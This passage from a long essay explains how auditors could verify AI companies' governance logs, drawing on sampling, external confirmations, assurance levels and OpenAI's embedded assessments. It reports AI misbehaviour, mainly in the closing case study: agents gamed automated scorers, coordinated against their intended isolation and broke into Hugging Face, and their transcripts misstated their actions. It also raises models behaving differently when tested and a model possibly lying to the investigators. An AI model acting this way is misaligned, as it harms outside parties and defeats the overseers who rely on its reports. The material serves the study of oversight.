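The fourth step is usually the closest an auditor can get to what the approver saw. If the account had a 60-page report open for 40 seconds and approved the release a minute later, the approval is genuine, but it is weak evidence that anyone considered the report. The auditor can report those times without guessing what the person was thinking. If the company's document system keeps only the latest version of each report, the step fails, and the auditor must report that the evidence no longer exists. Under the release policy suggested earlier, the approval would contain the report's hash, but the operator must also keep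 the file.

### How many entries to check

Tracing an approval this carefully may take days, so the auditor usually checks a sample. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish audit regulator's version of the international sampling standard, defines a sample as statistical only if the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results.

Suppose that 1% of the decisions in a very large log broke policy. An auditor who checks one decision at random has a 99% chance of missing the problem, and one who checks *n* decisions has a 0.99 to the power *n* chance of missing it every time. If the auditor wants that chance to be at most 5%, the smallest *n* that does this is 299, which brings it to 4.95%. So 299 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one breach.

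If a share *p* of the decisions broke policy, an auditor who checks ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) of them at random, rounded up, has at least a 95% chance of finding a breach. For small shares, that number is close to 3 / *p*. Smaller logs need fewer checks, because ruling out one compliant decision raises the share of breaches among the rest by more than it would in a large log.

| Share of decisions that broke policy | Checks in a very large log | Checks in a log of 1,000 decisions |
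|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 57 |
| 1% | 299 | 258 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 950 |

The last row shows that sampling is a poor way to find a rare, serious breach. If one decision out of 1,000 was a cover-up, the auditor has to examine 950 of them for a 95% chance of including it. Releases and waivers are few and important enough that the auditor should examine all of them, and sample only routine approvals and agents' actions. An older UK edition of the standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530 Audit sampling*, explains that each item in a statistical sample must have a known probability of being selected. An auditor can therefore sample a larger share of some groups than others, as long as the calculation accounts for the difference.

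A sample with no breaches cannot support the claim that every decision complied with policy, although a single breach would contradict it. An auditor who checks 299 decisions and finds no breaches can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all decisions broke policy. In a log of 100,000 decisions, there could still be hundreds of breaches. If there were 500, a sample of 299 would miss them all about 22% of the time.

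If an auditor finds one breach and keeps checking until the rate looks acceptable, the chance of a wrong conclusion rises above the stated 5%. A plan that allows one breach needs 473 checks for the same confidence about the 1% limit, and the auditor has to choose that plan before looking at any entries.

All these figures depend on random selection. If the operator picks the 299 decisions, it can pick clean ones, and the auditor's 95% means nothing. Witnessed checkpoints make a fair draw easier to arrange:

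1. A witness cosigns a checkpoint, which fixes the number of entries and their contents.
2. The auditor lists the entries that record decisions and draws from that list with its own random number generator.
3. The operator supplies each selected entry with an inclusion proof.

The operator learns which entries the auditor wants only after it can no longer change them. The second step matters because most entries in a log may record technical events. If only 5% of entries record decisions, 299 draws from the whole log would include about 15 decisions.

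The log must also be complete. If a company made 10,000 decisions and omitted from the log the 100 that broke policy, an auditor could examine all 9,900 entries and find nothing wrong. To test for missing entries, the auditor needs a second sample, drawn from a list that somebody else keeps, such as a cloud provider's record of which models the company deployed.

Finally, the arithmetic assumes that the auditor recognises every breach they see. Failing to do so is an example of what the ISA calls "non-sampling risk", the risk of a wrong conclusion for any reason unrelated to sampling. An auditor who noticed only 37% of breaches, the share of altered records that human readers flagged in Dai and colleagues' study, would need about 810 checks instead of 299. Comparing each selected decision with outside evidence is usually better than reading several hundred more entries.

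### Asking third parties directly

The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, defines an external confirmation in its version of ISA 505 as evidence that an auditor obtains as a direct written response from a third party. The standard also requires the auditor to control the requests, including what to ask and whom to ask.

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows why that control matters. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. Wirecard had claimed that trustees held large sums for it at banks in Asia. The *Financial Times* reported that month that between 2016 and 2018 EY had not asked OCBC, a Singapore bank, to confirm directly that it held the money. According to people the newspaper interviewed, EY had relied on documents and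 screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard itself. By 2020 the money was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines, but both said Wirecard was not their customer and the documents showing the accounts were false. EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 accounts.

EY described the affair as an elaborate fraud involving parties in several countries, and enough people working together can deceive even a careful auditor. But the banks' answers in 2020 suggest that asking them directly can reveal a lot. Witnesses would not have helped, because the documents were false from the start.

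A company could mislead an AI auditor in a similar way by forwarding a PDF of a laboratory's report or showing the laboratory's website on a shared screen. The auditor should find the laboratory's contact details independently and ask it for a list of every report on the model, with the date and recipient of each. *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, from the English accountancy body ICAEW, recommends writing to a named person who knows the subject, and says the auditor may ask about terms and conditions as well as amounts. For a safety test, the auditor could ask whether the company had asked for a delay, a change of wording or an unreported second attempt.

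Under ISA 505, a reply that differs from the company's records is an exception. For example, a laboratory might say it sent a failing result on 3 March when the log dates the test 6 March. The difference may be innocent, since the laboratory could have sent the report to someone on holiday, so the auditor would next check the email gateway. If the laboratory doesn't reply, the auditor needs evidence from elsewhere. UK auditors are not allowed to use negative confirmations, which ask the recipient to reply only if something is wrong. This rule is sensible for AI audits too, because a busy laboratory may ignore the letter, so its silence isn't evidence that the log is right.

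The company may refuse to let the auditor contact someone. ICAEW explains that if the refusal is unreasonable, or if other tests cannot supply the evidence, the auditor must consider how this affects the audit opinion and tell those responsible for overseeing the company. AI developers often have confidentiality agreements with testers, so an operator that wants a clean audit should make sure those agreements permit confirmations.

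### What the opinion means

At the end of an audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free from material misstatement, and claims "reasonable assurance" for it. ISA 200 describes this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, and doesn't attach a percentage to it. The 95% in the sampling example applies to one test, while the opinion combines many tests with the auditor's judgement about the company.

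ISAE 3000 also allows an engagement with limited assurance. The practitioner does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a material problem. For a governance log, the difference could look like this:

- Reasonable assurance: in the auditor's opinion, the company's releases in March met version 1 of its release policy in all material respects.
- Limited assurance: nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the releases failed to meet that policy in any material respect.

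A company may be happy to describe either result as "independently audited", so customers should check which kind it bought. (Proposals for AI audits also include a separate scale of AI Assurance Levels.)

An auditor who finds a material problem gives a qualified opinion if the problem is limited, or an adverse one if it affects the accounts as a whole. If missing evidence could hide a problem that widespread, the auditor declines to give an opinion. Declining is similar to the "undecidable" verdict on a claim about an AI agent, but investors treat it as very bad news, so companies have a strong reason to keep their records.

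### How often financial audits fall short

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors. Its inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms in 2025 and found 23% of the audits deficient, down from 38% in 2024 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Here, an audit is deficient if the firm gave its opinion without enough suitable evidence.

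| Auditors | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| US firms of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Foreign firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

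The PCAOB also inspects audits of brokerage firms, where the results are worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66% of inspected audits had faults in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before.

These rates do not describe audits in general, because the inspectors choose most audits for their apparent risk and only some at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). A deficient audit also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the CAQ, which represents the US audit profession, reports one restatement of accounts among 312 audits reviewed. That is reassuring about the accounts but less so about the audits, since an auditor who gathers too little evidence may have had an honest client.

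The sharp fall at the Big Four may not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that if earlier trends had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17% instead of 8%. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which EY credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The blog post notes that the government had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. It suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the new board or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. Rates also fell steeply at smaller US firms, which have much less political influence, so pressure from the Big Four is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Either more lenient inspections of all firms or better audits would fit the figures.

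Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports a different trend abroad. In a survey by an international group of audit regulators, inspection findings rose by one percent from 2024 to 2025, continuing an increase that began after 2022.

AI audits will probably be worse than financial audits at first. The methods are newer and the firms are mostly smaller, and PCAOB inspections find deficient audits more often at small firms outside the global networks than at the largest firms. Nobody yet inspects AI auditors in the same way, so customers won't have even a disputed figure for how often AI audits are deficient.

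### Where the comparison with accounting breaks down

The table compares witnesses, financial auditors and AI auditors as they typically work in 2026.

| | Witness | Financial auditor | AI auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A log's checkpoints | A company's accounts | Claims about AI systems and the decisions behind them |
| Evidence | Signatures and consistency proofs | Books, contracts, controls and confirmations | Logs, test results, interviews and whatever else the company lets it see |
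| Standard | A published protocol | Auditing standards for the work, and accounting standards for the accounts | ISAE 3000 can govern the work, but there is no agreed standard for safety |
| Conclusion | The log has only grown since the last checkpoint | The accounts are free from material misstatement, with reasonable assurance | Depends on the engagement |
| Liability | Usually only what a contract provides | Lawsuits and professional penalties, which vary by country | Mostly a matter of contract, with few settled rules |
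| Public oversight | None | Regulators such as the PCAOB and the FRC | Little so far |

The lack of a common safety standard causes the most trouble. Accounting rules limit how companies may report the same unpaid debts, but two AI developers may grade the same failed test differently while both follow their own policies. An auditor can check whether a release met the company's policy, but a weak policy is easy to meet. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditing needs meaningful safety and security standards for companies to meet. They also want auditors to be able to set their own measures instead of only checking the ones a company has chosen. Until such standards exist, an auditor should publish the policy next to the conclusion so that readers can judge how demanding the policy is.

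Accountants also benefit from double entry, the practice of recording every transaction in at least two accounts. A sale on credit increases both revenue and the money that customers owe. ACCA notes that testing whether sales occurred therefore gives some assurance that the debts exist. If a sale was invented, no customer will pay the debt, and someone may eventually ask why. An invented approval in an AI system's log leaves no unpaid debt or similar discrepancy for someone to notice. A second party that also logs events can provide some of this cross-check, but only for events it sees.

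Audits of AI systems can also go out of date faster than financial audits. Last year's accounts stay the same after the auditor signs them, so an opinion about them can remain useful for years, but an AI company may change a model, its instructions or its safety filters the day after an audit ends. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. In the March case, the auditor could tie a conclusion to the model's hash, making clear that it does not cover the next version. Brundage and colleagues also propose combining periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes decisions, with fresh reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring in between.

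An AI model may also behave differently when somebody tests it, unlike boxes in a warehouse, which do not change when an auditor counts them. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and applied full pollution controls only then. An AI model may detect similar clues without anyone having programmed it to. A log entry that records a passed safety test could then be accurate and still be poor evidence of how the model treats real users.

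To check for this, the auditor can compare the test results with a random sample of the model's real conversations from the weeks after release. It can also repeat some real requests in a setting that the model is unlikely to recognise as a test. Both checks require private data and a working copy of the model, which few companies readily share.

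## Giving an auditor access and stating what was verified

The company controls nearly all the evidence that an auditor needs to trace the approval of 4 March. It can refuse requests or supply files that someone has already edited, so the terms of access limit what an audit can find.

### What an auditor needs to see

Auditors need whole logs, because whoever prepares an extract decides what it includes. If the company exports "all entries about the release", an employee has to decide whether a failed test counts. Inclusion proofs for the exported entries would not reveal an entry the employee left out. With the whole log, the auditor can recompute the root hash, compare it with a cosigned checkpoint and draw its own random samples.

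Decision records include release checklists, waivers, meeting minutes and the messages in which staff raised objections. Training records show which data the model learned from and which behaviour the company rewarded. If the questions from a safety test were in the training data, a pass may show only that the model memorised the answers. Interviews cover what nobody wrote down. In the March dispute, a tester may be the only source for a conversation about the failed result on 3 March.

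*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model itself into three levels, called black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including the ability to train it further.

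Deeper access helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving one particular dangerous reply to a prompt. An evaluator who collects 1,000 replies has about a 10% chance of seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can calculate the reply's probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. Evaluators also need a version of the model without its safeguards, because the safeguards can hide what the model is able to do.

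Even good access is of little use if the auditor has only a few days to use it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It got four and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

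### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. Each level adds to the access granted at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Black-box queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself is true |
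| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions, computing use and past incidents, and interviews across departments | The sampled areas resemble the rest, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, without a break | White-box access, detailed logs, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
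| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, hardware checks, and short-notice visits by several separate teams | Nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat, and the hardware and cryptographic tools are sound |

In the March dispute, an AAL-1 auditor would test the model and largely accept the company's statement that nobody saw the failed result until 6 March. An AAL-2 auditor would read the release checklist and interview the testers. That would probably expose a careless company, but a release team that had agreed on a story and deleted its messages might still pass. An AAL-3 auditor would already have been monitoring relevant internal messages when the team deleted them.

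Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers (those building the most advanced models) because companies could provide it immediately and a few pilots had already done so. They admit that some other fields would not call AAL-1 work an audit, but consider it better than a company's self-assessment. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, because AAL-2 auditors base their conclusions on direct evidence gathered over months. Such an auditor could report, for example, that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for one model. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

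They were much less sure about the upper levels. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. AAL-3 needs records of computing use reliable enough to reveal an undisclosed training run. AAL-4 needs hardware that can prove what it has been running, and mathematically checked software to record it. Both levels also take more of the company's time and expose more of its secrets, which is hard to justify where the risks are modest.

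The recommended levels therefore suit honest companies that make mistakes. A reader who suspects deliberate concealment, as the former employee in the March dispute does, should not take much comfort from an AAL-2 conclusion. (Charnock and colleagues use the confusingly similar labels AL1 to AL3 for degrees of access alone.)

### Protecting secrets

Developers have reason to be careful about giving auditors access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could work out a model's size from its word probabilities, and that people who review several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Four kinds of protection can reduce these risks, but each still requires some trust.

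The simplest arrangement is to have auditors read sensitive material in the company's offices. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI staff escorted them, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. The auditor has to trust that the files on those devices are genuine and that nobody is changing them in response to what the auditor opens. Bringing in a copy of a cosigned root helps only if the company's device calculates hashes correctly.

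A company can also restrict access to a few named people, give them accounts that expire, and record every file they open. This makes a leak less likely and easier to trace. But their colleagues cannot check their conclusions against the evidence, so readers depend heavily on the judgement of two or three people.

Secure hardware lets two parties run a test together without showing each other their secrets. They first agree on a test program. A processor loads it into a sealed area, called a secure enclave, and signs a hash of it. Both parties check the hash, then the company sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted. Only the agreed result comes out. If the company could see the questions, it could train its model on them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and AVERI, an audit research institute that Brundage leads, ran a pilot to keep the questions hidden.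 MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes the Google researchers as saying that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

With an enclave, both parties still have to trust the chip's maker and the program they agreed on. The evaluator must also trust that the company loaded the same model it uses on its live servers, unless someone can compare the two models' hashes. Charnock and colleagues also mention the inconvenience of needing all parties online at the same time.

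A zero-knowledge proof can do some of this without special hardware. It convinces a checker that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In a toy version, a company proves that it knows a secret number, 7. Every result below is the remainder after division by 23. The company has published 13, the remainder for 2⁷ = 128.

1. The company picks a random number, 5, and sends 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
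2. The auditor picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, in this case 3.
3. The company calculates 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 and sends 4, the remainder after division by 11. (This is allowed because 2¹¹ leaves 1.)
4. The auditor calculates 2⁴, which is 16, and 9 × 13³, which also leaves 16. The two match, so the proof passes.

A company that didn't know the secret could prepare an answer to only one of the 11 challenges, so a few rounds would expose it. The random 5 keeps the company's answer from revealing the 7. With numbers this small, the auditor could find the 7 by trying every power of 2, but real systems use numbers far too large to search.

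More elaborate proofs cover whole computations. A company could publish a hash of its model and later prove that the model with that hash scored 92% on a certain test. The auditor would still have to trust that the company uses that model, that the test is a good one and that the company has not withheld worse results on other tests. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large computations.

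Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs would do little to settle the March dispute. Both sides have to agree on the question before using them, but an auditor who finds a puzzling message has to be free to follow it up. For human decisions, having a small team read files on site is still the practical choice.

### The auditor's own security

An organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target for thieves. METR (2026) describes two security incidents from that year.

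In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app, which the researcher had built largely with AI, turned off its login check without warning. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its access key to an AI developer's public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits that the developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use the models heavily and the key had no spending limit.

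In May, attackers who may have wanted access to unreleased models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. During the same period, METR's public website for viewing test transcripts had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data. The site's database was not supposed to hold anything sensitive, but someone had put some sensitive model outputs there by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. In the March incident, METR's security consultant found no theft beyond the one key. This account is METR's own, and METR made minor wording changes after showing a draft to several AI companies, but few organisations publish their near-misses in such detail.

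METR already had strict rules for its most sensitive work. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs. They refer to the model by a codename, such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. Both incidents began in less guarded places. The researcher in March had no access to sensitive data, and the outputs in May were in the wrong database. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and added spending alerts. Other auditors should expect to do the same before asking for raw logs, because a developer that wants to refuse access can point to incidents like these.

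### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes work between March and June 2026 that used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information about how the companies used them. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to go further by giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had made a similar promise, and later hired the consulting firm Accenture.

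On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. Much of what follows about METR and Goodfire comes from passages of OpenAI's post quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

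| Assessor | Subject | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors | Selected models at several stages of training, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | Two reports, with redactions that OpenAI may request |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model from that run, and its training, test and monitoring records | Findings subject to OpenAI's general rules on publication |
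| Transluce, for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, some of the tests, many transcripts, and safety documents | One report, with redactions and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Findings as the work goes on, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

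OpenAI can refuse to give Apollo information on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold data merely because they make the company look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Redactions follow the same principle. If a redaction removes the evidence behind a conclusion, Apollo may explain how that affects the conclusion.

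Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. The committee is the only audience outside OpenAI's management named in the terms for results on internal models, so the public will learn nothing from Transluce about these models, which may be more capable than any on sale.

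These terms are better than those of the July pilot, in which METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Assessors still have far less access than an employee, as Transluce itself says. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects mainly that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment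 is narrower than METR had proposed.

For anyone relying on a governance log, what the assessments cover matters more than these limits. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo's access to models and training data is close to AAL-2 in places, but AAL-2 also calls for decision records and interviews across the company. Nobody in this first phase is assigned to trace a release approval. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

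### Whether employees will speak to assessors

Interviews depend on employees believing that they can speak safely. On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, publicly gave their accounts of the dismissals. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

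Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely about safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

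OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and they described a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter had mentioned. They also wrote that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remains committed to embedding outside assessors. They declined to give details, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

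The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not published its investigation, and people who had mishandled information might well describe it as ordinary collaboration. In either case, OpenAI's remaining employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with outside assessors, and they cannot tell from the public statements what conduct was permitted.

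Some of the November terms make that worse. Assessors from Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so a worried employee cannot raise a problem in confidence. Apollo also cannot publish anything it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, and Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But five employees could describe the same ignored test result without their account appearing in the report.

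An audit contract could deal with much of this by stating which subjects employees may discuss, letting the auditor choose whom to interview and meet them without a manager present, and forbidding the company to ask who said what. The auditor should also contact people who have recently left, as it would in the March dispute, where the main allegation comes from a former employee. The contract could require the company to show an independent third party its reasons for dismissing anyone who has spoken to the auditor.

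### What an audit report should state

To judge an auditor's conclusion, a reader needs to know the conditions under which the auditor reached it. If an auditor examined the disputed release, the report's first page could contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whether each release in March met version 1 of the release policy, and whether the release team had seen the failed test before 5 March |
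| Evidence seen | The whole log up to the checkpoint that witnesses cosigned on 31 March, the laboratory's list of reports, and interviews with nine people, six of whom the auditor chose |
| Evidence refused | The release team's messages from 3 to 5 March, which the company withheld as legally privileged |
| Conclusion | Every release met the policy. The auditor could not decide what the release team had seen |
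| Redactions | Two passages on test methods, which did not affect the conclusion |
| Level of assurance | AAL-2, assuming that the company was not actively deceiving the auditor |
| Expiry | 30 September, or earlier if the company changes the model or the release policy |

The scope should make clear whether the auditor ran its own tests or checked the company's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls checking the company's work a confirmatory assessment. The assessor examines how the developer did its assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Both approaches are useful, but a company that never tested for a particular danger could still pass a confirmatory assessment of the tests it did run.

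Each refusal needs its own entry, with the request, the company's reason and the effect on the conclusion. Otherwise, "we found no evidence that the team had seen the result" could mean either that the auditor read every message and found nothing or that the company withheld them all. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 2026) reported a warning from Nightingale's researchers that the limits on access might leave Apollo without a definitive finding. If that happens, the list of refusals may be the most useful part of Apollo's reports.

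Readers of a redacted report cannot check whether the hidden text matters. The auditor should mark each redaction, say who asked for it and why, and give the full report to someone the company does not control. The auditor can also publish a salted hash of the full report, so a court that later obtains the report and the salt can check that the text is the auditor's final version.

The report's finding that the March releases met the policy concerns the past, so it stays valid unless new evidence contradicts it. In September, however, the report stops being a reason to assume that the company still works the same way.

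## A worked case, the 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents

In August 2026, three outside researchers studied how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They described their terms, evidence and doubts in detail, so the case is a good test of the methods covered so far.

From 7 July, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents attempt ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a known software flaw to retrieve a secret code. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got one often looked for a way to cheat the automated scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on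 Hugging Face, which escalated on 11 July. Hugging Face locked out the last of them on 13 July.

### The terms of the investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. The investigators could request data and question OpenAI's researchers, nine of whom spoke to them in some depth, but could not search the company's systems themselves. They had some of the evidence that AAL-2 calls for, but only days to examine it instead of months.

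OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

These exclusions left out the kind of human decision that a governance log is meant to record. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, paused some evaluations, and approved a restart on 7 July. The first of the runs that led to the attack began later that day. None of the seven questions covered who approved the restart or what they knew about the agents' earlier behaviour.

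OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It also commented on emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The report's figures are probably more trustworthy than its praise for OpenAI's openness.

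### The evidence and its gaps

At first, OpenAI chose which transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning) the investigators saw. It searched for signs of the intrusion and supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. To check how much these covered, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

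The investigators had already asked for broader data, but OpenAI had said that collecting it would take too long. After their second draft described the gap, OpenAI produced 1,196 transcripts selected with a simple search for the board's name. That brought the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, so they could be 95% confident that agents outside the set had written fewer than 4.7% of the messages.

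This was a completeness test like those in financial auditing, but OpenAI supplied both records. The test also could not detect an agent that had joined the attack without writing on the board.

Agents' working environments sometimes reset and erased recent activity, and some transcripts ended early, so the investigators had, by their estimate, a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. At least 96 transcripts were also wrong in places about what the agent had done.

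The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. On that day, OpenAI replaced the system that held an earlier message board, and the company says the replacement erased the board's messages. The investigators also do not know why a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. If an employee stopped them, a governance log should contain that decision.

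The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at step 10 and 14:20 at step 50, they would put step 30 at 14:10. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up 20 exact times, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. The larger test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the known times cluster together and the method is least accurate where they are sparse.

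Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. It searched the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators had little time to review the results of some searches. They read selected passages and found errors. The model had left a large amount of data out of one chart and had reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. An early search for deception missed the misstated transcripts.

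About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them about what the agents did. AI readers can also misjudge evidence without lying, as those in the *Hearsay* experiment did.

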